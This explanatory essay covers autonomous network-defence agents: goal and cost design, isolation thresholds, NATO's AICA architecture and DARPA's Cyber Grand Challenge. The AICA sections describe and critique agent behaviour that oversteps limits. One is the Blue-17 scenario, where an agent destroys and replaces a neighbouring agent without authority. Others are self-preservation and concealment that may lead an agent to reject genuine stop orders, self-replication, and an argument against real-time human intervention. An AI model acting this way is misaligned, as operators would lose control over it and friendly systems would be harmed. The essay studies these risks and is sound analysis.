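# Autonomous decision-making in security systems under goals of threat mitigation and risk minimisation

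## What it means for a security system to decide for itself

An autonomous security system is software that watches a computer network for signs of attack, then chooses and carries out a response without waiting for a person to decide. Many organisations already automate the watching. Sensors on laptops, servers and network equipment record logins, file changes and connections, detection software turns suspicious patterns into alerts, and analysts read the alerts and decide what to do. The analysts have fairly few options. They can block an outside address, disable an account, cut a machine off from the rest of the network (called containment or isolation), or wipe the machine and restore it from a clean copy. All of these responses hinder an attacker, but most also stop somebody from working.

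The argument for letting software decide is mainly about speed and volume. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) describes defenders who cannot keep up with the number of attacks, have too few skilled people, and can expect attackers to automate more of their own work. But software lacks an analyst's background sense of what matters. An analyst about to disconnect a hospital server has some idea of what the wards will lose, whereas a program takes that loss into account only if its designers found a way to include it in the goal.

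### Rules and choices

The simplest way to speed up a response is to fix it in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for executives, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), describes platforms that apply "playbooks", which tie a set action to a specific event, such as isolating the machine that the event came from. This is automation, because a person made the decision when writing the playbook and the software only has to recognise the trigger. A playbook is fast and easy to inspect, but it responds the same way whenever the trigger matches, including in situations its author did not foresee. If it responds to regular network activity, it can significantly disrupt services, so the directorate tells organisations to have skilled staff continually adjust and test it.

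Autonomy begins when software compares actions by their expected effect on a goal. A defensive agent is software that observes a computer system and acts on it to stop, limit or undo attacks. It needs an estimate of the network's state, a list of possible actions, a way to predict the result of each, and a goal by which to rank those results. It takes the action that ranks highest, observes what happens, and repeats the process. *Checkmate, cyber security?* (Bosch, Fransen and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes this process with a loop that IBM devised for self-managing computers. The loop's four steps are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and all of them use a common store of knowledge.

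In their example, an energy company's imaginary defender, Athena, detects an intruder using stolen credentials. Athena compares how several responses would affect the company's own processes, its suppliers and its customers, then carries out the best one. The same alert could lead to a different response at another company, or at the same company a day later, whereas a playbook would vary its response only if its author had anticipated both cases.

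The prediction can take quite different forms. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks against emulated copies of them, sorts defenders by how they arrive at an action. Scripted agents run a fixed sequence with no reasoning at the time, so they count as automation. Planning agents build a sequence from a model of the network's current state. Reinforcement-learning agents learn a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, by trial and error in a practice environment. Whatever they predict is implicit in the policy and hard to extract. Agents built on large language models draw on knowledge from their training and reason in text, which at least gives a reader something to examine.

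Bosch and colleagues define autonomous security operations as a system's ability to perform certain operational security tasks "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". They point out that autonomy in general means self-governance, the ability to set and follow one's own rules of conduct, but that engineers usually mean something simpler. On their account, the system's behaviour still results from its design, its development and its sensor data. If an autonomous defender shuts down the wrong server, the explanation lies in one of these, and people made the relevant decisions months earlier without that server in mind. This is presumably why Bosch and colleagues treat meaningful human control as a requirement of such systems and not as an alternative to them.

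### Degrees of autonomy

Designers can separately adjust which actions are open to a security agent, who approves them, and whether the agent may revise its plan. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a training framework for cybersecurity AI, instead ranks autonomy on a single scale, from level 0 (no tools) to level 5 (no human intervention under any conditions), adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. A single scale is useful for comparing products, but it merges these separate settings.

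An agent's action space is the set of actions open to it, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as whatever the agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. An agent that can only block outside addresses can do limited harm under any goal, but if it can also disable accounts and stop servers, a bad goal can halt a company. Whether an action can be undone also matters. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it. A laptop cut off from the network may take a minute to reconnect, but wiping its disk destroys any work that was not backed up, even if a manager approved the wipe.

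An agent may need approval for every step, for some steps, or for none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the middle case, in which a user specifies in advance which actions need a person's consent. But an agent told to ask before doing anything consequential must first judge which actions are consequential. It could treat blocking a single address as trivial when that address belongs to the firm that processes the company's card payments.

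*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for the use of generative models in software security, disputes that requiring approval for every action is the safest policy. Citing work by Parasuraman and Manzey on complacency in people who supervise machines, it argues that reviewers who must approve every action at high volume catch fewer errors than auditors who check a sample of what a well-bounded agent did. It lists several conditions that favour more autonomy, including that the action is reversible, that the time to decide is shorter than a competent review, and that delay itself helps the attacker. Isolating a laptop during a ransomware outbreak plausibly meets all three. Shutting down a hospital's medication server may meet the last two but not the first, since nobody can give the missed doses on time afterwards.

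In practice, defensive systems have so far been given limited autonomy. Among the systems covered by *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 85.7% of the defensive ones and 100% of the offensive ones could execute some actions autonomously. The defensive systems mostly kept to lower-risk work, such as sorting alerts, or to predefined remedies, while the offensive ones more often chained steps into a complete attack. The survey attributes these differences partly to developers of defensive tools deliberately limiting autonomy out of concern for safety and accountability.

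Freedom to revise the plan gets less attention than approval, but it matters a good deal against an opponent who reacts. A script that isolates a machine, restores it and reconnects it will complete all three steps even if the intruder has meanwhile moved to a neighbouring machine. A planning agent can drop the restoration and follow the intruder. However, a series of individually permitted steps can add up to something no one would have permitted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, warns that agents may chain actions in unanticipated sequences and so turn minor errors into major ones. It recommends explicit control flows, meaning a fixed outline of permitted steps within which the agent plans.

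None of these settings has to be permanent. Bosch and colleagues propose levels of autonomy that operators can adjust while the system runs. For example, a company could let its agent isolate office machines freely at night but require a call to the duty engineer during working hours.

### Four ways to set a goal

Threat mitigation means reducing the chance that an attack succeeds, or the harm it does. Risk minimisation means choosing the action with the lowest expected or worst-case loss, which may include losses the defence itself causes. Both phrases are clear enough to a person, but an agent needs something it can calculate with, or at least follow. Designers have four main ways of supplying this.

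One way to express a goal is as a score. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each outcome in training, and the agent is trained to maximise that score. Oesch and colleagues suggest building the score from weights on confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it), integrity (keeping it from unauthorised change) and availability (keeping services working for their legitimate users). A company that handles payment cards might put most of the weight on confidentiality, while another organisation might put it on availability. They think operators should be able to change the weights without retraining the agent, which would help because an organisation's priorities can change.

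A cost is arithmetically a reward with the sign reversed, but listing costs encourages designers to write down what the defence breaks as well as what the attack breaks. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues apply this to intrusion detection systems, the software that raises alerts. They give each attack a damage cost and a response cost, and multiply both by the importance of the target. An attack that knocks a machine out of service has a base damage of 30. A firewall has an importance of 5 and a Unix workstation 2, so the damage is 150 on the firewall and 60 on the workstation. When the response costs more than the damage, the system should only log the event. In their figures this applies to probes, in which an outsider scans the network for weak points, because the damage is 2 and the response costs 5 or more.

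If the system responds to a false alarm by cutting off a legitimate connection, Lee and colleagues suggest counting the damage as equal to that of a denial-of-service attack on the same target, because a legitimate user loses access either way. This is an apt measure, since disconnecting a healthy server also harms its owner in roughly the way an attacker might.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test of such penalties in an agent that acts on realistic but isolated networks. An outside party that had designed the network's functions rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. When the attacker reads or alters data on a machine, the defender incurs the matching rating as a penalty. The penalty for shutting the machine down is its availability rating, and the penalty for restricting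 its outside connections is half of that. For a machine with an availability rating of 4, these penalties are 4 and 2, so the agent has a reason to prefer restriction wherever it would stop the attack just as well. The factor of one half is an assumption, and it looks too low for a web server whose whole purpose is to answer outsiders.

Lee and colleagues warn that trying to quantify every factor is usually misleading, because some harms cannot be measured in money or any other common unit. *Survivor* (2019), a system that keeps an operating system running through an intrusion, therefore uses labels such as "low" and "high" to find the response that reduces availability the least while preserving the service's core functions. Labels are cruder than numbers and open to bias, but they do not require records of past intrusions, which most organisations do not have.

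Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint cannot be outweighed by any expected benefit. A grave enough threat will justify disconnecting a server if doing so carries a penalty of 50,000, but not if a constraint forbids it. Such constraints are an agent's rules of engagement. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guide recommends deny lists and safety policies at the software interface, where a forbidden command fails whatever the agent has calculated. These limits are as rigid as a playbook, so they prevent the agent from disconnecting a protected server even when that server is spreading ransomware.

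Written instructions are the newest method, and they suit agents built on language models. The 2026 guide gives "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal that an agent could take from a user's directions. Anyone can write such a sentence, and it can include context that would be hard to express in numbers. However, it does not specify how much risk an hour of uptime is worth, so the model has to decide. The guide lists misread intent as a common risk and advises adding explicit rules about what not to do. A rule that exists only as text is still weaker than a deny list because, as the guide also notes, these agents may bypass their instructions to reach an objective.

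### What the goal leaves out

Whatever the method, a goal leaves some things out. A side effect is harm done by a defensive action that the goal counted too little or not at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the standard source for this problem in machine learning, describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper argues more generally that an objective covering one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could damage many other things in the room. The designer wanted something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on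 the environment", and nobody knows how to write those constraints down in full.

Amodei and colleagues consider a blanket penalty on change as a way around the listing problem. The simplest version penalises the agent according to how far the world has moved from its starting state, which makes the agent resist changes that other people make. A network defender under this penalty would presumably fight new employees' accounts and routine software updates. A better version compares the result of acting with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive. This requires a sensible definition of passivity, and Amodei and colleagues observe that stopping suddenly does not count as passive for someone carrying a heavy box. The same applies to a defender halfway through moving patients' records off an infected server.

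Such harm can also occur when designers are careful. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes it to models that ignore parts of the environment, and describes some incompleteness as unavoidable in any complex setting. A designer who cares about the hospital's door locks may still not know that they depend on an old machine listed in the inventory as a spare.

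In network defence, the goal most often leaves out availability, but it can leave out security instead. The 2026 guide describes an agent with the task of maximising uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. Designers who want both availability and security usually speak of resilience, the ability of a system to keep doing its job during an attack and to recover afterwards. A network with every machine unplugged is safe from intruders but isn't resilient, because it can't do its job.

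### When isolating a machine pays

A small calculation from weather forecasting makes the conflict precise. Richardson uses it in *Predictability and economic value* to show how someone should act on a forecast that gives only a probability. A road authority deciding whether to grit the roads on a night when ice is possible faces the same problem as an agent deciding what to do about a suspicious machine.

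Let p be the probability that the machine is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls it. Isolating the machine does harm C, because its users lose access whether or not an attacker is there. Leaving it connected does no harm if it is clean and harm L if it is compromised, so the expected harm is p × L. Isolation does less harm on average when C is less than p × L, so the system should isolate the machine when p is greater than C/L.

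Now take two machines in a hospital, with invented figures in any currency.

| Machine | Cost of isolation (C) | Loss if compromised (L) | Threshold (C/L) | Expected loss if left connected at p = 10% | Cheaper course at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 200 | 20,000 | 1% | 2,000 | Isolate |
| Medication server | 50,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 20,000 | Leave connected |

Suppose the sensors indicate a probability of 10% for each. The agent isolates the laptop, because doing so would lose the hospital 200 and avoid an expected loss of 2,000. It leaves the medication server running, because disconnecting it would lose the hospital 50,000 and avoid an expected loss of only 20,000. The agent is slower to isolate the server, even though it is by far the more valuable target, because the hospital would lose so much without it.

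A fixed rule that isolates any machine at 10% disconnects both the laptop and the server, and disconnecting the server costs 30,000 more than the expected loss it avoids. Raising the threshold to 25% suits the server, but to save 200 it leaves the laptop connected while the expected loss climbs towards 5,000. Richardson likewise observes that nobody can choose a suitable forecast threshold for a user without knowing that user's ratio of cost to loss. A playbook could hold a separate threshold for each machine, but someone would have to revise the list whenever a cost changed, for example when the hospital brought a backup server into service and C fell.

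Suppose the designers wrote a goal that counts only compromises. This sets C to zero for every machine, so the threshold is also zero and the least suspicion justifies isolation. Sensors on a working network will rarely justify a probability of exactly zero, so the agent isolates the laptop, the medication server and everything else it can reach. The calculation is correct, and a hospital with no working computers would score well on this goal. Better estimates of L would not help, because zero divided by any loss is still zero. A goal that counts only uptime sets L to zero instead, and then no probability is high enough to justify isolation.

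The rule assumes that isolation prevents all of the loss and that p is known, but these assumptions may not hold in real networks. If isolation prevents only half of the loss, perhaps because the attacker has already copied the data, the threshold doubles, to 2% for the laptop and 50% for the server. Richardson notes that forecasters can generally correct unreliable probabilities by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but a hospital has few confirmed intrusions to compare with, and attackers try to keep the sensors' readings low. If the true probability for the server were 30% when the sensors suggested 10%, leaving it connected would carry a higher expected loss than isolating it.

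The rule minimises the average loss over many decisions, but a hospital might reasonably accept a higher average loss to avoid a single ruinous event. The rule also treats each machine and each moment separately, but an intruder on the laptop may be heading for the server, and an agent that can wait for another reading faces a series of linked decisions under uncertainty.

C may be the figure most open to error, because it depends on how the hospital works and the sensors cannot measure it. If someone enters the cost of disconnecting the medication server as 5,000 instead of 50,000, the threshold drops from 25% to 2.5%, and the agent takes the server offline at a 10% suspicion.

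## A NATO design for an agent that defends a military computer alone

The Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA, is a design for software that would run on a military vehicle's computers, find malware (hostile software) and remove it without outside help. A NATO research group worked on it from 2016 to 2020 under Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) gives a general plan of the parts such an agent needs and how they connect. The group hoped that a common plan would let agents from different NATO countries work together. As far as its members knew, nobody yet had an agent with these abilities.

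The group limited the problem to a single vehicle, vessel or drone with one or more computers on board. It assumed that malware had already reached at least one of these computers, or was suspected to have, so AICA starts work after other defences have failed.

### Why the agent would be on its own

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) starts from a shortage of experts, as Oesch and colleagues do. Autonomous machines make the shortage worse, because a drone has nobody on board and a vehicle's crew is unlikely to have the skill or time to hunt malware during a battle.

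Specialists at a remote centre could do the work only over a working link. Kott expects sophisticated malware to degrade that link, or fake the traffic on it, as one of its first actions. On a battlefield, the enemy may also jam the radio, or the crew may keep it silent to avoid detection. Kott also argues that the defence may have to react within seconds or less, because someone who takes control of a fast car or an aircraft in flight can kill people before a response team has read the alert.

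Of these arguments, the lost link makes the best case for autonomy, because software on the vehicle may meet a situation that no playbook covers while it cannot reach a human operator. A shortage of staff is a reason to automate routine work anywhere, and the need for speed is a reason for any fast response, including a playbook.

Kott thinks the agent is necessary even if it is less capable than a competent remote team, and he wants a clear protocol for passing responsibility between the agent and the centre. Bosch and colleagues also worry about losing communications. For Athena, their imaginary defender of an energy company, they suggest redundant lines to critical sensors and processes, but laying a second cable is not an option for a vehicle that the enemy is jamming.

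### One decision, from sensing to learning

The architecture has five functions: sensing and identifying the state of the world, planning and selecting actions, collaborating and negotiating, executing actions, and learning. Kott and colleagues illustrate the planning function with a vehicle in combat, and the same example can illustrate the other four.

Sensing gathers logs, network traffic and the results of file checks. It also cleans the data, since an enemy may feed the agent bad information. The agent then compares the data with a model of normal operation and with patterns it has learned. Here it finds a changed system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. Either could be a sign of compromise, so the agent starts to plan.

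Planning relies on two functions. One takes the current state and returns the feasible actions, in this case doing nothing, shutting down radio Y, or shutting down the whole computer system. The other takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow, possibly with probabilities. It might predict that shutting down radio Y leaves the file as it was and causes weapon system Z to malfunction. The planner applies the two functions in turn to build a tree of actions and consequences, in which each path is a possible plan. With three actions at every step and a single outcome for each, ten steps give 59,049 paths, so the planner has to discard most of them early.

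The action selector compares the predicted states with the agent's goals. Each goal is a function that turns a state into a degree of success. The agent may have several goals, such as keeping the vehicle's information intact, keeping the crew safe and completing the mission, and their relative importance can change during the mission. Shutting down the radio would presumably rank low in combat, because of the weapon, and higher in a depot.

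The selector also edits the plan. It removes steps that do not fit the situation, the goals or constraints such as the vehicle's technical configuration, and adds preparatory, precautionary or follow-up steps. Suppose the planner proposes to restore the altered file from a backup and then restart the computer. If the vehicle is moving and its navigation runs on that computer, the selector might drop the restart and add a step that saves the altered file for later study. But malware already running in memory could survive without a restart, so removing steps may make an effective plan ineffective. The selector can send a plan back to the planner for refinement, which takes time.

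If the agent needs help, it can negotiate with agents on other machines. In one example, an agent warns its neighbour that a service they both run is malicious. The neighbour may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, agree to stop it if the first agent takes over one of the neighbour's tasks, or ignore the warning. The execution function then carries out the plan's steps in order and monitors them and their effects. If it finds any status other than "done", it adjusts the plan.

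Finally, the agent stores the episode as a list of actions and observations, with a value for the outcome. In one of the group's sketches, an agent has a goal of reaching a value of at least 0.75. It finds an earlier episode that began with the two actions it has just taken and ended with a value of 0.83, so it repeats the rest of that episode's actions.

Kott and colleagues offer a deliberately simple method for calculating the value, in which experts rate how strongly each observation suggests enemy activity and the agent adds up the ratings as a negative score. They call it "not really workable", partly because it ignores any damage the agent itself does, as a goal that counts only compromises would. Shutting down the entire computer would earn the best possible score, zero, because there would be no enemy activity left to observe on it.

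The agent may not have time for all this deliberation. In urgent situations such as combat, the selector accepts one of the first plans it receives, such as restoring the changed file. Kott adds that an agent with no time to reason may have to use "condition-action" rules, which work like a playbook, so it would not be acting autonomously in the very fastest attacks. The need for speed is therefore a stronger reason to put a defender on the computer than to let it choose its own response.

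*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar idea from the group's 2017 workshop in Prague. The agent would first look for a pattern it already knows, then apply machine learning on the spot, then ask a human operator, then search a few moves ahead, and finally enter a fail-safe state. It would move on whenever a method gave no acceptable answer, and skip the operator if there were no link or no time. A separate review stage would check each proposed decision before the agent acted.

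### A goal that includes side effects

Kott gives the agent's key goal as "defeating or degrading malware while anticipating and minimizing any resulting side effects". This goal covers the harm that the defence does, but it does not specify how much harm is acceptable. An agent could minimise side effects by doing nothing, or defeat most malware by wiping every disk. Under this architecture, the developers of each agent must decide how to weigh defeating malware against avoiding side effects.

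The design's rules of engagement allow the agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only on the computer where it resides and only after assessing the risks and benefits. The restriction to one computer protects other machines from the agent's mistakes, but not the agent's own machine, where it has administrator privileges.

Kott and colleagues write that the agent may "break" the friendly computer, disable important software, or corrupt or delete important data. Developers can reduce this risk but cannot remove it. The group argues that, in a military setting, the risk must be weighed against the death or destruction that the enemy may cause if the agent does nothing. Under the threshold for isolating a machine, a loss this large justifies a harmful response even when the probability of compromise is fairly low.

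That reasoning is sound for a vehicle under fire whose weapons the malware may control, but weaker for the same vehicle in a depot or for a false alarm. Kott's 2023 chapter extends the design to civilian machines such as self-driving cars and industrial robots, where he balances the risk against the "losses" from inaction. Some malware in a car may well threaten lives, but much of it will not, and an agent that weighed the risks as the military design does would break too many cars.

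### Whether a person should step in

Kott thinks that having a person watch the agent and intervene when it is about to do something harmful is unlikely to help. In his 2023 chapter, he previews an argument that intervening in real time may increase the harm. He had already written about the risks of autonomous cyberdefence with Ligo and Linkov in 2021.

His analogy is a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The passenger could take over and swerve, but has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert and less capable than the software, so the best course is to let the software drive. Kott considers the human's position even worse in network defence. Driving was designed for people from the start, whereas networks carry too much data, and events on them happen too fast, for the human mind to handle.

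The argument depends on whether the agent or its operators are more likely to avoid the collision, and Kott gives his judgement on this without measurements to support it. A few years earlier, Kott (2018) wrote in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* that operating intelligently in an environment as complex as a battlefield was beyond the AI of the time. AI has improved greatly since then, but an agent must still be shown to do this particular job better than its operators.

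The analogy is also limited to a decision that depends almost entirely on reaction time. A passenger who can't help with a swerve may still know that the bridge ahead is closed. Similarly, an operator might know that the unfamiliar transmission comes from a radio that mechanics fitted that morning. The operator can be useful without thinking faster than the agent, provided they know something the agent doesn't and have enough time to pass it on.

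Kott leaves people several ways to shape the agent. Before deployment, designers set its goals, fill its knowledge base, choose its decision methods and training data, and test its behaviour. During operation, supervisors can watch what it does and, at their own pace, change its goals, criteria and constraints or give it more examples to learn from, without taking it offline. But these later changes require a communication link, and the agent is needed largely because that link may fail. If a vehicle is out of contact, people can influence its agent only through what they did before the vehicle left.

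Bosch and colleagues, by contrast, make meaningful human control a key requirement and think that operators should be able to intervene "at probably each stage". They also think the rate of false alarms must be near zero before the human is removed from the loop. In their view, the system should confirm that an anomaly is an attack before acting on it. AICA in its urgent mode would fail this test, since a changed file and an unknown transmission are both anomalies.

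The two positions overlap. Bosch and colleagues also define autonomous operation as working without real-time human interaction, and the NATO requirements also include a controller who can observe, direct and modify the agent when circumstances permit. They disagree about whether a person should interrupt a decision already under way. Part of the difference comes from the setting, because an energy company can usually reach its own control room. But Kott's argument is about human ability, so it would apply even with a perfect communications link.

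### Decisions that could wait

Kott's argument is strongest when a delay of a few seconds would let the attacker succeed. Many defensive decisions can wait longer. For example, once an agent has cut a suspicious machine off from the network, there is often time for a person to decide whether to wipe the disk.

In one of the NATO group's examples, an agent is running a suspicious application in a sandbox, a sealed area where the application can't affect anything else. The agent asks the command centre whether to delete the application. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks that it can carry out the order, looks for critical services that depend on the application, and reports the result. If there is no reply, the agent decides for itself.

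Speed does not explain that last step, because the application is already contained. The agent cannot ask while the link is broken, but it could keep the application in the sandbox until the link returns. It may still be better not to wait, because the mission could last for days, the sandbox uses memory that a small computer can hardly spare, and malware sometimes escapes from sandboxes. But these reasons depend on the case, so a designer would have to argue them for each kind of irreversible action.

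If the agent may decide when nobody answers, an enemy could also remove the operators from the decision by jamming the radio. But jamming would protect the malware from deletion if the agent had to wait for an answer. A sensible compromise would let the agent contain a threat without approval, but require approval for deletion unless waiting would endanger the crew. Kott wrote in his 2018 article that direct human control might be limited to whether to take a specific destructive action, which is roughly the decision here.

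A longer scenario in the architecture report shows how easily an agent can move from containment to more drastic action. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott wrote it for a journal article, and the group reprinted it as an appendix. It follows Blue-17, an agent on a friendly device that malware has entered. The times in the scenario are only illustrative.

| Seconds elapsed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
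| 0.22 | It asks the command centre for instructions |
| 3 | With no reply, it asks two neighbouring agents |
| 10 | It stops waiting and chooses another course |
| 12 | It blocks or redirects the malware's communications |
| 23 | A late reply arrives from a neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | It installs a copy of itself in Blue-23's place |

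Blue-17 is not confident that it has found malware, so at 12 seconds it diverts the suspect into a honeypot, a decoy where it can observe what the suspect does. This is sensible because the agent can undo it. Its treatment of Blue-23 is harder to defend. An invalid signature shows that something is wrong with the message but does not prove that Blue-23 is compromised. Malware could forge a bad reply to make one healthy agent overwrite another. Overwriting Blue-23 would probably also erase evidence of any real compromise, and Blue-17 does it within about five seconds, without trying the command centre again. The overwriting also breaks the group's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer.

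People do help with the defence in the group's account of a slower attack. Malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment and tries to spread from the vehicle's control system to its battle management and communication systems. The agents quickly warn one another, refuse configuration changes and isolate their systems. The maintenance team then investigates and finds the malware while the vehicle is still parked.

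### Hiding from malware and answering to operators

Malware that knows about the agent will try to destroy it, so the design requires the agent to conceal itself, defend itself and resist compromise. The agent must also report data whenever its controller asks, and let the controller observe and direct it when circumstances permit. Communicating with the controller conflicts with concealment because any message may reveal the agent to the malware.

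The group relies mainly on covert communication to protect the agent. Blue-17 encrypts its request to the command centre, splits it into small pieces, hides them in ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes to an address that changes over time. This protects the agent only while both sides have working keys and a usable network. Even reading a sensor can expose the agent, since malware may intercept its request for data. Kott and colleagues therefore recommend that agents needing stealth sense only on demand, but acknowledge that such an agent could cut itself off from outside orders.

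The agent has to preserve itself because it cannot defend anything once deleted, but it may come to treat its own operators as a threat. A genuine order to stop and a forged one may look identical apart from the signature. The agent must check orders strictly enough to keep malware from switching it off, but not so strictly that its operators can't. Kott says that a trustworthy agent will not deceive friendly agents or human operators, but an honest agent can still reject a real order because its keys are out of date.

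Designers could rank a valid stop order above self-preservation and every other goal, but the group lists how and why to overrule an agent's goals as an open research question, along with the circumstances that should trigger a fail-safe. Learning could make the problem worse. According to the Blue-17 scenario, an agent should not learn that requests to the command centre are generally fruitless. Where the enemy jams most messages, that lesson would be accurate, so the designers would have to keep the agent asking despite its experience.

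Kott writes that safety may in exceptional cases require the agent to contact a human controller, enter a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy itself. In their workshop report, Kott and colleagues consider whether an agent with no acceptable options left should do nothing, act with less confidence than usual, terminate, return home or self-destruct. They conclude that no single answer suits every mission, so the choice has to be loaded before deployment. Each option can go wrong. For example, if malware has reached a drone's flight controls, an agent that deletes itself leaves the drone to the attacker.

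The workshop report also suggests that an agent might destroy itself at once, and perhaps the device too, if its rules of behaviour are changed in any way, to stop an attacker from turning it against its owners. Taken literally, this would let an attacker eliminate the agent by altering a single rule. It would also conflict with Kott's proposal that supervisors adjust the agent's constraints during operation, unless the agent could reliably tell an authorised change from tampering. Bosch and colleagues raise the general problem by asking "Who guards the guardian?", and note that a system with Athena's access would be the ultimate target for advanced attackers.

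### Copies and "good viruses"

An agent that can clean one computer could in principle copy itself to the next and clean that too. Welchia, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), did something like this in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that an earlier worm, Blaster, had also used. It removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the machine. But it did not check whether the owners wanted its help or whether the network had enough capacity, and the heavy traffic it sent out in search of more computers disrupted networks.

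Welchia is an example of a "good virus", an idea that security specialists had criticised and rejected before the NATO group began its work. Kott and colleagues reply that the criticism does not apply to AICA, because their agent may copy itself only under exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity, and only from one friendly computer to another that is authorised to receive it. They add that it would operate only in military environments, where the usual concerns do not apply. In his 2023 chapter, Kott keeps the point about authorisation but no longer relies on the military setting, which would not cover a civilian car.

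Authorisation answers the objection that a good virus enters machines without their owners' consent. It doesn't by itself prevent congestion, since authorised copies also use network capacity. The workshop report describes a related problem with network gateways that have each learned to reduce performance when a single source suddenly sends more traffic. This response is reasonable for each gateway on its own, but in an emergency all of them may slow down together when people most need the network.

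The paper that describes the Blue-17 scenario proposes further limits on how the agent copies itself, citing the Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as programs that spread further than intended. A certain number of machines might have to approve each copy, and a copy outside its network would have to remove or destroy itself. The paper calls for more research on the effects of combining these controls. The rule for copies outside the network depends on the agent correctly identifying where it is, and malware that can fake communications might be able to mislead it.

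### The AICAproto21 prototype

AICAproto21 is a prototype with several of AICA's features. Its developers built it from open-source software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so that they could finish quickly and add capabilities later. Kott reports that it took a defensive action in response to an indicated attack, and that the approach is easy to scale and likely to work well on different platforms. The response shows that working software can go from an alert to a defensive action, but it is not evidence that an agent can foresee a weapon malfunction, weigh several plans under fire or make better decisions than an operator.

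The group had expected those abilities to take much longer. Kott and colleagues sketch a programme of roughly eight or nine years. The first two years would cover planning and execution, ending with experiments that compare the agent's repair plans with those of experienced human defenders. The next three or so would cover learning and multiple, possibly conflicting goals, and the last three or four would cover human interaction, stealth and trustworthiness. On that timetable, developers would have an agent that could plan and carry out destructive actions several years before they had worked out how people should supervise it.

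## DARPA's 2016 contest between machines that patched their own software

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a tournament in which seven computer systems attacked one another's software and defended their own, with no human input. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The NATO group began planning AICA that year, but the finalists' machines already existed, and the organisers scored their actions in every round. Researchers can use these scores to work out when a defensive action helped and when it did more harm than the attack it guarded against.

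*CGC*, DARPA's summary of the programme, describes the aim as building systems that could reason about flaws, write patches (program changes that remove or block a flaw) and install them on a network in real time. More than 100 teams entered. The final lasted nearly twelve hours, and the top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

### What the machines could do

The final used 82 small network services, custom-written with hidden flaws, and every team started with identical copies. About fifteen services were usually in play at once, and the selection changed over the 96 rounds. For each service, a team's machine could replace the program with a patched version, filter the traffic that reached it, or leave it alone. It could also look for flaws and submit attacks, which the organisers ran against the other teams' copies. An attack succeeded if it crashed the program in a controlled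 way, which stood in for a hostile takeover, or if it read four bytes of secret data, which stood in for theft.

Nobody could repair a machine once the final had begun. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, recalled that Mechanical Phish, which came third, was only about three months old and ran into several bugs during play. The winner, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, did nothing useful for about the last 30 rounds.

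No team had seen the services before, so the machines had to find each flaw and build each patch without a playbook written in advance. But the decision to install a patch often followed a simple rule the team had set beforehand, and for Shellphish that rule affected the final placing more than the quality of the patches did.

### The scoring rule

The scoring is described by its designers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*. For each service in each round, a team's score was:

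score = availability × security × evaluation

The published totals multiply this by 100.

Availability measured how well a replacement program still worked, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was the lower of two scores, functionality and performance. Each service's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests, and the functionality score depended on the share of these tests that the replacement passed. The performance score depended on how much extra memory, processor time, clock time and file space the replacement used. The organisers based it on the worst of these overheads, counting file size at a quarter of its value, and did not penalise the first 5%.

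The security score was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the team's copy of the service that round, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals whose copy the team successfully attacked, up to 2.

The score had to include availability because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure and "exceedingly easy" to write. It ignores every request, so it can't be tricked into revealing a secret. In slides for a talk three days after the final, Shellphish (2016) gave a one-line example that just exits, and noted that it fails the functionality checks. Price and colleagues multiplied the score's terms rather than adding them so that a team could not win by excelling at only one.

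Under this rule, a working service that no rival had exploited earned 2 points before any bonus for attacking, an exploited one earned 1, and an offline one earned 0. An outage therefore lost a team twice as many points as a successful attack did. This might suit a public website, but a company holding payment records would probably prefer an hour offline to an hour of theft. The rule also counted an attack only in the round when it happened, although a company cannot undo the theft of its records.

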